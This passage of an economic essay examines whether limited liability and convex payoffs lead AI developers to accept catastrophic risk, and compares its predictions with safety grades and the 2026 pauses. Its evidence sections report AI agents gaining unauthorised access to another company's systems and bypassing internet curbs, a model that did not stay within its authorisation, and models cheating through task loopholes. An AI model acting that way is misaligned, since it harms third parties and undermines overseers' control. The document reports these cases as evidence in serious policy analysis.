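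Requiring companies to put up money in advance can reverse the effect. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state required them to post bonds. A bond guarantees money for cleanup even if the driller goes bankrupt, and the firm that issues it has reason to charge a careless driller more. Among small producers, environmental results improved substantially and production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

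Moving dangerous work into a shell company would be harder in frontier AI, because whoever trains the model needs computers worth billions. Two other ways to limit liability look more plausible. A large company can keep its AI business in a subsidiary, as SpaceX may do with xAI, and hope that courts protect the parent's other assets from claims. Small firms, which have few assets to lose if an agent does damage, can build risky services on someone else's model.

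### When the commercial gamble is also the dangerous one

The polluters saved money and made their neighbours' lives more dangerous without making their own income noticeably less certain. A developer's choices can also affect the risk to others and the risk to its own finances separately. Suppose a debt-free developer is worth 100 and considers three changes to its current plan.

| Choice | Company's value | Average for the owners | Average harm to outsiders | Average for an option with a strike of 100 |
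| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A costly training run that may fail | 70 or 150, equal odds | 110 | 0 | 25 |
| Skipping tests for a harm nobody can trace | 102 | 102 | 5 | 2 |
| Skipping tests for a harm everyone will see | 102, or 0 with a 3% chance | 98.9 | 3 | 1.9 |

The training run has by far the widest range of commercial outcomes, but if it fails, its funders bear the loss. Skipping tests for an untraceable harm leaves the company's value certain while exposing strangers to, say, a 0.1% risk of losing 5,000. Everyone with a financial claim on the company gains from skipping the tests, however the claim's payoff is shaped. A cap on investors' returns, like OpenAI's former one, would not discourage this, because the gain is too small to reach the cap.

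Convexity changes the decision only in the last row. There, ordinary shareholders refuse and an employee with new options accepts, as with the shortcut in the discussion of executives' options.

A costly training run can also be dangerous if it succeeds, whereas a model that fails to learn much cannot help anyone build a weapon. Suppose a successful run has a 1% chance of producing a model that causes 4,000 of harm. The expected harm is then 20, twice what the run adds to the company's average value. The company would pay at most 150 of the damage, which costs it 0.75 on average. Its owners would still gain 9.25, so they would go ahead even if their claim on the company's value were perfectly linear. If success raised the company's value only to 120, the run would lower its average value to 95 and shareholders would refuse, but the employee with options would still expect to gain almost 10.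 An analyst therefore needs to know whether a gamble would be profitable on average before blaming convex pay for it.

It also matters whether the victims are customers. As Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it. The company therefore bears the expected harm through lower prices, even if it could never pay the damages. This applies when an AI agent deletes a customer's files, but not when a model helps a stranger start an epidemic.

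When weighing a decision, a board member could ask whether customers would find out about the worst plausible accident and leave. If they would, the shareholders already have a reason for caution, and the people to watch are those with options or bonuses tied to growth. If customers would never find out, the shareholders lack that reason and need watching themselves.

### Owners who would die too

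Limited liability protects owners' houses and savings, but not their lives. If an AI system killed everyone, its owners would die too, and no court would be left to award damages. How much of this risk they accept depends on how likely they think it is, how much they expect to gain if it does not happen, and how much they value further wealth.

City AM reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence.

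Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, published in 2024, asks how much of this risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction every year that people use it, and people can stop whenever they like. Let c be consumption, with today's level as 1, and let death have a utility of zero. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, logarithmic utility is 6 + ln(c). After T years, the average is

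e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

This is highest when T is 40. By then, consumption has risen about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, utility becomes 7 − 1/c, and further wealth loses its value much faster. The best time to stop is then after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is only about 4%.

The same two utility functions give the largest one-off risk of death that a person would accept for a permanent increase in consumption.

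| Increase in consumption | Logarithmic utility | Coefficient of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 to 2 | 10% | 8% |
| From 1 to 1,000 | 54% | 14% |
| From 1,000 to 2,000 | 5% | 0.007% |

With a coefficient of two, utility can never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk of death above about 14%. Someone who already consumes a thousand times as much as an ordinary person would accept almost no risk of death to double that consumption. If a founder with a $20 billion stake has these preferences, money cannot explain why he would accept a 10% chance of his own death.

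He may have other reasons. Estimates like Hubinger's describe the danger from AI as a whole, and he may believe that his own company adds little to it or even reduces it. Or he may expect AI to cure diseases, which can make someone with little use for more money accept a much larger risk. Jones finds that longer lives have this effect because years of life gained are directly comparable with years lost. Someone with a constant 1% risk of dying each year can expect to live another 100 years. If medicine halved that risk, he could expect another 200. If he cared only about the average length of his life, he would accept up to a 50% chance of dying immediately in exchange for that improvement.

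A selfish owner who fears death still ignores most of the harm, because he counts his own life and not the other eight billion. He also receives a far larger share of the profits than other people do. In Jones's model, society accepts a risk in return for gains that everyone shares. But someone who owns no part of a developer may face the same chance of extinction for a much smaller benefit, and nobody has asked whether he accepts it.

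### Making owners pay for more of the harm

The company in the first example is already strictly liable, but it launches anyway because liability beyond what it can pay doesn't deter it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this, which *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes and criticises. Courts would add punitive damages for smaller harms that tend to accompany the uninsurable ones. Suppose the company, which is worth 100, also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same danger. Adding damages of 95 to each such accident would charge the company 19 on average, close to the part of the expected harm that it now escapes, and the launch would no longer be profitable. If the chance of a minor accident were only 10%, the court would have to add about 190, which is more than the company is worth.

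Trout doubts that courts could estimate these correlations well, or find enough smaller harms to punish. Such damages might also violate the constitutional right to due process, and developers might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

**Required insurance** affects the company's decision before any accident happens. A fairly priced policy for the full 2,000 would cost 20 a year, more than the 6 the company would gain, so it would drop the launch. It would never buy this policy voluntarily, because 95% of the payout would cover damages that it could not have paid itself. If the risk were only 0.1%, the policy would cost 2, and the company could go ahead with a launch that is good for society. The main drawback of asset requirements is that a rule requiring the company to own 2,000 before launching would have blocked even this launch.

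Insurance can also make a company less careful. An insurer that can see whether the company runs the safety test will charge it less for doing so. If the insurer can't see this, the premium stays the same, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to run the test. Shavell finds that in this case an asset requirement may be better than insurance, because it leaves the company's own money at stake. An insurer can inspect a boiler more easily than it can judge whether a developer has tested a model thoroughly. On the other hand, LawAI compares AI insurers to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and therefore gains when one house becomes less likely to set fire to the next. An insurer that covered several developers would have a similar reason to pay for safety research they could all use.

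At present, nobody offers AI developers enough insurance. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, nor "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to insure against a catastrophic incident. The company also says it might be unable to insure some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025 and was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims.

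Insurers are also withdrawing cover from businesses that use AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites 2,369 exclusions for generative AI that insurers had filed in general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of 2026. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The withdrawal may be temporary. Semafor notes that insurers lost heavily on cyberattacks in the 2010s before they learned to price them, mostly by charging more and covering less. But insurers had many cyberattacks to learn from, and if they wait for a record of AI catastrophes before covering them, the cover will come too late.

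**Shared residual liability** would make other developers pay the damages that the responsible developer cannot. Friedman proposes dividing this amount according to each company's riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools.

In the running example, suppose the company has four rivals, each also worth 100. With pooling, the rivals would lose everything in a disaster too, and the victims would receive 506 instead of 106. The launch would cost the rivals 4 on average, which is less than the 4.94 the company gains, so the five companies would still launch if they decided together. Pooling stops the launch only if the industry's combined wealth is above 600, so it would work better with members the size of Alphabet and Meta than with five startups.

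A developer might be less careful if its rivals had to help pay for the damage it causes. Friedman answers that they would pay only after the responsible company had spent everything it had, so its incentive to be careful would be no weaker than it is now. But he also thinks it might sometimes be better to keep that company in business, for example if it were close to an important safety discovery, and saving it would weaken the threat of losing everything. The formula could also make a developer that spends heavily on careful work pay more than a smaller, reckless one, because the careful developer still has large models and high revenue. And if courts rarely hold anyone liable, there will be no unpaid damages for the rivals to share.

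**Catastrophe bonds** would bring in money from investors outside the industry. A developer sets up a separate company that sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. Investors receive a high yearly payment, but if a specified disaster happens, their money is used to cover the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that developers should pay investors less if an independent index rates their safety practices as better.

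The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the sum insured every year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their combined cover would be $350 million to $500 million, less than 0.5% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The incentive would also be weak, because the difference between the lowest and highest rate on $100 million of bonds is $4 million a year, which a company with $250 billion in cash would barely notice. AI Frontiers expects the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory.

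Investors would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a disaster. If the bond pays out only after a court ruling, victims may wait for years. If the payout depends on something easier to measure, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission, the bond may pay when no harm has occurred or fail to pay when it has. A serious accident would probably also push down AI shares, so investors who hold both the shares and the bond would lose on both at once and would ask for a higher return.

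None of these arrangements can compensate anyone for extinction, and Trout notes that governments could not pay for it either. He proposes instead charging developers a fee for every large training run, based on its estimated risk, and spending the money on safety research. Because the fee is collected in advance, it can reflect harms that nobody would survive to pay for. American nuclear operators paid the government for similar protection, but their fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so it gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully.

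Trout would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, and would pay respondents more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. This rewards honesty if people expect most others to be honest. Because developers have a reason to understate the danger, he suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The method still works only if experts can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. That estimate is multiplied by the loss of eight billion lives, so raising it from 0.1% to 1% would make the fee ten times as large.

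## Compare the predictions with what developers have done

If convex payoffs make developers take risks, developers with different payoffs should behave differently, and a developer should become more careful as its payoffs become more linear. The table lists four predictions that follow from this. The middle column gives a result that would count against each prediction. An analyst should write these results down before looking at what developers have done.

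| Prediction | What would count against it | Record to December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investor-funded developers accept more tail risk than Google and Meta | Anthropic and OpenAI take at least as many precautions | Fails for Anthropic and OpenAI, fits xAI |
| Developers that are behind or near default accept more than leaders | Laggards take as much care as leaders | Fits loosely for laggards, untested for default |
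| Tolerance falls as payoffs become linear | Caution rises just as much where payoffs stay the same | One case fits, but so does its counterexample |
| Tolerance responds to liability | Developers ignore a change in what they would have to pay | Hardly tested |

### Safety grades, company by company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' precautions. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades from the last two editions and the summer grades in the two areas most closely related to tail risk. "Safety frameworks" covers companies' published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and "existential safety" covers their plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI.

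| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
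| Mistral | None | F (0.33) | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which grew on outside investors' money, both score higher than Google and Meta. xAI also depended on investors until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and the three companies average 1.86, against 1.67 for Google and Meta. Adding Mistral, a French startup, to the first group and Alibaba Cloud, part of a large Chinese company, to the second brings the averages to 1.48 and 1.40. Scores among the investor-funded developers range from 0.33 to 2.66, so a developer's source of funding is almost no help in predicting its score.

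The grades measure precautions, mostly those that companies disclose, and only indirectly reflect how much risk a company accepts. The institute admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that company reports are truthful. xAI did not answer the institute's survey for this edition, which may explain part of its fall. The institute also has a view on policy, and its president, Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation when he discussed the previous edition with Fortune (2025).

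A developer with good safety procedures can still be taking more risk than its competitors, because the most capable models need the most precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grades for existential safety, but several reviewers described both as "racing towards recursive self-improvement, risking an irreversible loss of control".

Tests of the models themselves give another ranking. Gray Swan, a safety startup, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But newer Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text. An analyst who chose one of these tests after seeing the results could make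 Google look either reckless or careful.

### Developers that are behind or in debt

xAI comes closest to the indebted gambler of the theory. It had substantial debt in 2025 and trailed the leaders, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But its grade fell after SpaceX bought it, which should have weakened its shareholders' reason to gamble. Its low grade fits the theory, and the timing of the fall does not.

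Meta also trails the leaders, yet it rose from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle, which suggests that who runs a company can matter more than its position in the race.

Across all nine companies, those with the strongest models generally have the best grades, as the theory predicts. But there are more ordinary explanations. Smaller developers have less money for safety staff, and a model that is a year behind may need fewer safeguards. The institute also cautions that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments because their government relies more on regulations and official standards.

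No leading developer seems to have come close to default during this period, so the prediction about default remains untested. A collapse in a developer's share price while its computing commitments stayed the same would test it.

### Four companies weaken their promises to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

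Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy cites a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

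Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold. Once a model reached one, Anthropic had to introduce very costly protections or even pause. A founder who is about to miss a funding milestone faces a similar temptation. Dropping the automatic pause makes it easier to assess models honestly, but it also removes the promise that the assessment was supposed to trigger.

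OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their promises too, according to the Future of Life Institute. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements "contingent upon competitor behaviors", and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Reviewers similarly criticized all the developers with frameworks for leaving themselves free to apply their rules less strictly if competitors do.

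The theory doesn't easily explain why Google and Meta retreated from their promises along with Anthropic and OpenAI, because Google's and Meta's shareholders have almost no convexity in their payoffs. If convex payoffs had caused the retreat, those two companies should have kept their promises for longer. Competition affects all four companies and explains the pattern more simply. Convexity might still have played a part if Anthropic or OpenAI loosened its rules first and the others followed to keep up. An analyst could check this by putting the changes in date order.

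A rule that allows a developer to pause only when it has a comfortable lead resembles the race-model result in which leaders play safe and laggards gamble. But a developer concerned only about public danger might write the same rule if it thought that pausing while rivals advanced would barely reduce that danger, so we can't infer the motive from the rule alone.

A later version of the policy, from July, adds a safeguard for cases where Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model partly because its rivals' models make the extra danger small. Anthropic must then compare its capabilities and precautions with those of its rivals. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk assessment, which the chief executive and one other officer can normally approve. This gives a veto to trustees who would gain nothing from a gamble,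 which shareholders who wanted as much risk as possible would be unlikely to ask for.

### The pauses of 2026

Since the institute finished collecting evidence in June, several developers have held back work they could have sold. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September it paused other training and tool-using work on its most capable models after another incident, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

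OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had postponed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

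These decisions count against the idea that people with sharply convex claims control the developers. In the earlier example of the shortcut, only the holder of new options gained by going ahead, so ordinary shareholders would have stopped, as these developers did.

The pauses are much weaker evidence of how developers treat harm they would not have to pay for. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents that could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so a company that cared only about its own value might also have paused training. Meta's delay is also compatible with self-interest, since a faulty launch would hurt a business worth more than $1 trillion.

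OpenAI's delay was also short. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the week of Anthropic's listing, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so the shelving left it without a new top model for perhaps a month or two.

Leaders have also called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, asking the industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI has also admitted some, though Mowshowitz called them only "somewhat embedded".

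A company gives up little by saying that everyone should slow down as long as nobody has to. But the absence of a joint pause is weak evidence that developers don't want one, because competitors who agree to restrict their output may break competition law. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise developers on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

### Anthropic after its listing

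Anthropic's listing on 19 November made some of its investors' payoffs more linear, so the theory predicts that Anthropic would then take less risk. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation and announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Amodei said no safety incident had caused it, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained advanced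 model in research on future models.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. That claim needs confirmation, because the page is a repost with hostile commentary.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the previous one, according to Mowshowitz. As a rough estimate, if revenue kept growing at that rate and all the growth came from new models, a six-week delay would leave revenue about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been, or about $2.6 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay. Even so, the delay is a meaningful sacrifice, and a larger one than the prospectus had led Mowshowitz to expect.

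The delay fits the prediction, but the listing probably did not cause it. The founders, who control the company, already held shares with a nearly linear payoff. Amodei had called for a slower pace two months before the listing. OpenAI, which did not list, paused several times in the same few months, so developers became more cautious whether or not their payoffs changed. The listing may still have made the delay easier, because a company that has just raised more than $100 billion can afford to wait.

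Expected regulation is another possible explanation. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass AI laws that had stalled. A developer that expects new rules has reason to adopt some early and to try to influence the rest.

OpenAI's removal of its cap on returns in October 2025 should have had the opposite effect, because early investors could again profit from an extreme success. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions of the index, but the winter edition came out after the cap was removed, so the grades are not a true comparison of OpenAI before and after the change.

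There is even less evidence about how developers respond to liability. Five developers published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which shows that they respond to the law at least in what they publish. None of those deadlines clearly changed how much a developer would have to pay for a disaster. AI has not yet had a legal change that tests the effect of liability, as the court ruling and the bonding rule did in the studies of polluters. Amodei proposes that developers should remain liable under existing law even if they follow the new rules, which would preserve whatever deterrent liability now provides.

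### Other reasons to accept the risk

Five rival explanations could produce much of the same behaviour without convex payoffs.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A race in which everyone shares the danger | Developers loosen their rules however they are financed, but would accept strict limits that bind everyone | Well |
| A belief that a careful developer should lead | The developer pays for safety but tries to stay at the frontier | Partly, at Anthropic |
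| Founders who think the risk is small | Leaders give lower estimates than outside experts | Well at Mistral, badly at Anthropic |
| Large expected benefits | Developers resist any slowdown, even one that binds everyone | Badly since September |
| Government pressure | Caution and haste follow what officials ask for | Well for some releases |

Anthropic's latest policy closely matches how labs behave in the **race models**. Anthropic would wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days.

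A leader protecting its position might make the same proposal. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video startup, said in response to the essay that rules for frontier developers would let established companies keep others out. That motive is possible, though Anthropic had little lead over OpenAI to protect. By the week of the listing, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest model on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another.

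Amodei's own explanation is that he believes a careful developer should lead. He argues that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices because job applicants and customers prefer them. He concedes that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei also admits a company can set an example from second place. If so, setting an example is a weak reason to race for first. A better test is what a developer does when caution costs it money. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, while Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

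Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. That costly refusal is hard to explain by profit. However, it concerned what customers may do with existing models, so it is little evidence of how fast Anthropic is willing to build more powerful ones.

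**Founders who think the risk is small** may dominate the industry because people who are more worried stay out of it. Suppose ten people could each start an AI company, and their estimates of the chance of disaster are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, with an average of 11%. If only those with estimates below 7% enter, there are three founders, and their average estimate is 4%. The industry would then consist of optimists even if nobody had a convex payoff.

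The reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risk, which fits the prediction. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% does not fit it, but he also wrote that the risks can become "very small" with the right choices, so he may think that his own company adds little to them.

**Expected benefits** are among Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause, along with the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Someone who cared mainly about curing diseases would regret any delay, even one that applied to everyone. Both Amodei and Altman, however, have called for a slower pace, so the benefits may explain why they will not stop, but not why each is reluctant to slow down alone.

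**Government pressure** can tighten or loosen the limits on developers. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners because the American government had asked it to. The government had earlier intervened to restrict two Anthropic models. The developers' own caution does not explain these restrictions. But Trump has argued for milder rules, citing the danger of China catching up.

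These explanations can also reinforce the financial one. A founder whose fortune depends on racing may find it easier to believe that the world needs him to win. Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz.

### How an analyst could fool himself

There are too few developers for a statistical test. Of the five large American ones, three grew on investors' money and two belong to established companies. Even if all three had scored below the other two, that pattern would occur by chance one time in ten. The developers are also not independent cases, because they copy one another's policies and respond to the same rivals.

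Finance and beliefs have also changed together. OpenAI dropped its cap on returns when its chief executive said he no longer expected one dominant developer. Anthropic's founders worried about AI from the start and gave people with no financial stake in the company the power to appoint most of its board. A difference in the two companies' conduct could therefore come from their payoffs, their expectations or the kind of people they attract.

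Leaders tailor their statements to an audience, so what a company gives up is better evidence for separating these causes than what its leaders say. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus, written for investors, played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Five weeks later, Amodei's essay for the public emphasised both.

The number of launches is a poor measure of how much risk a developer takes, because it mostly reflects how many products the company makes. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A count of launches would therefore rank it among the industry's biggest risk-takers, although its shareholders have almost nothing to gain from risk as such. The count also ignores how dangerous each launch is. Ten launches that each carry a 0.01% chance of catastrophe add up to a risk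 of about 0.1%, while a single launch with a 2% chance is 20 times as dangerous. Models that a developer uses only internally, including those it uses to build their successors, are not counted at all.

The theory becomes impossible to refute if an analyst calls every launch a gamble and every pause a way to protect the chance to gamble later. To avoid this, the analyst should look for decisions where someone inside the company had already identified a serious danger and a safer choice was available at a known cost. The analyst should then ask whether the company's choice would have been profitable for ordinary shareholders, or only for people with convex claims.

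OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes close to meeting this standard. The company had a release date but gave up the release after its own tests found that the model exceeded its authority. That counts against the theory, although customers might well have noticed the fault. A harder case would be a danger that only the developer knew about and that nobody could later trace to the developer. Outsiders will rarely learn what a developer decided in such a case, but evaluators with the same access as employees might, if developers let them publish their findings.
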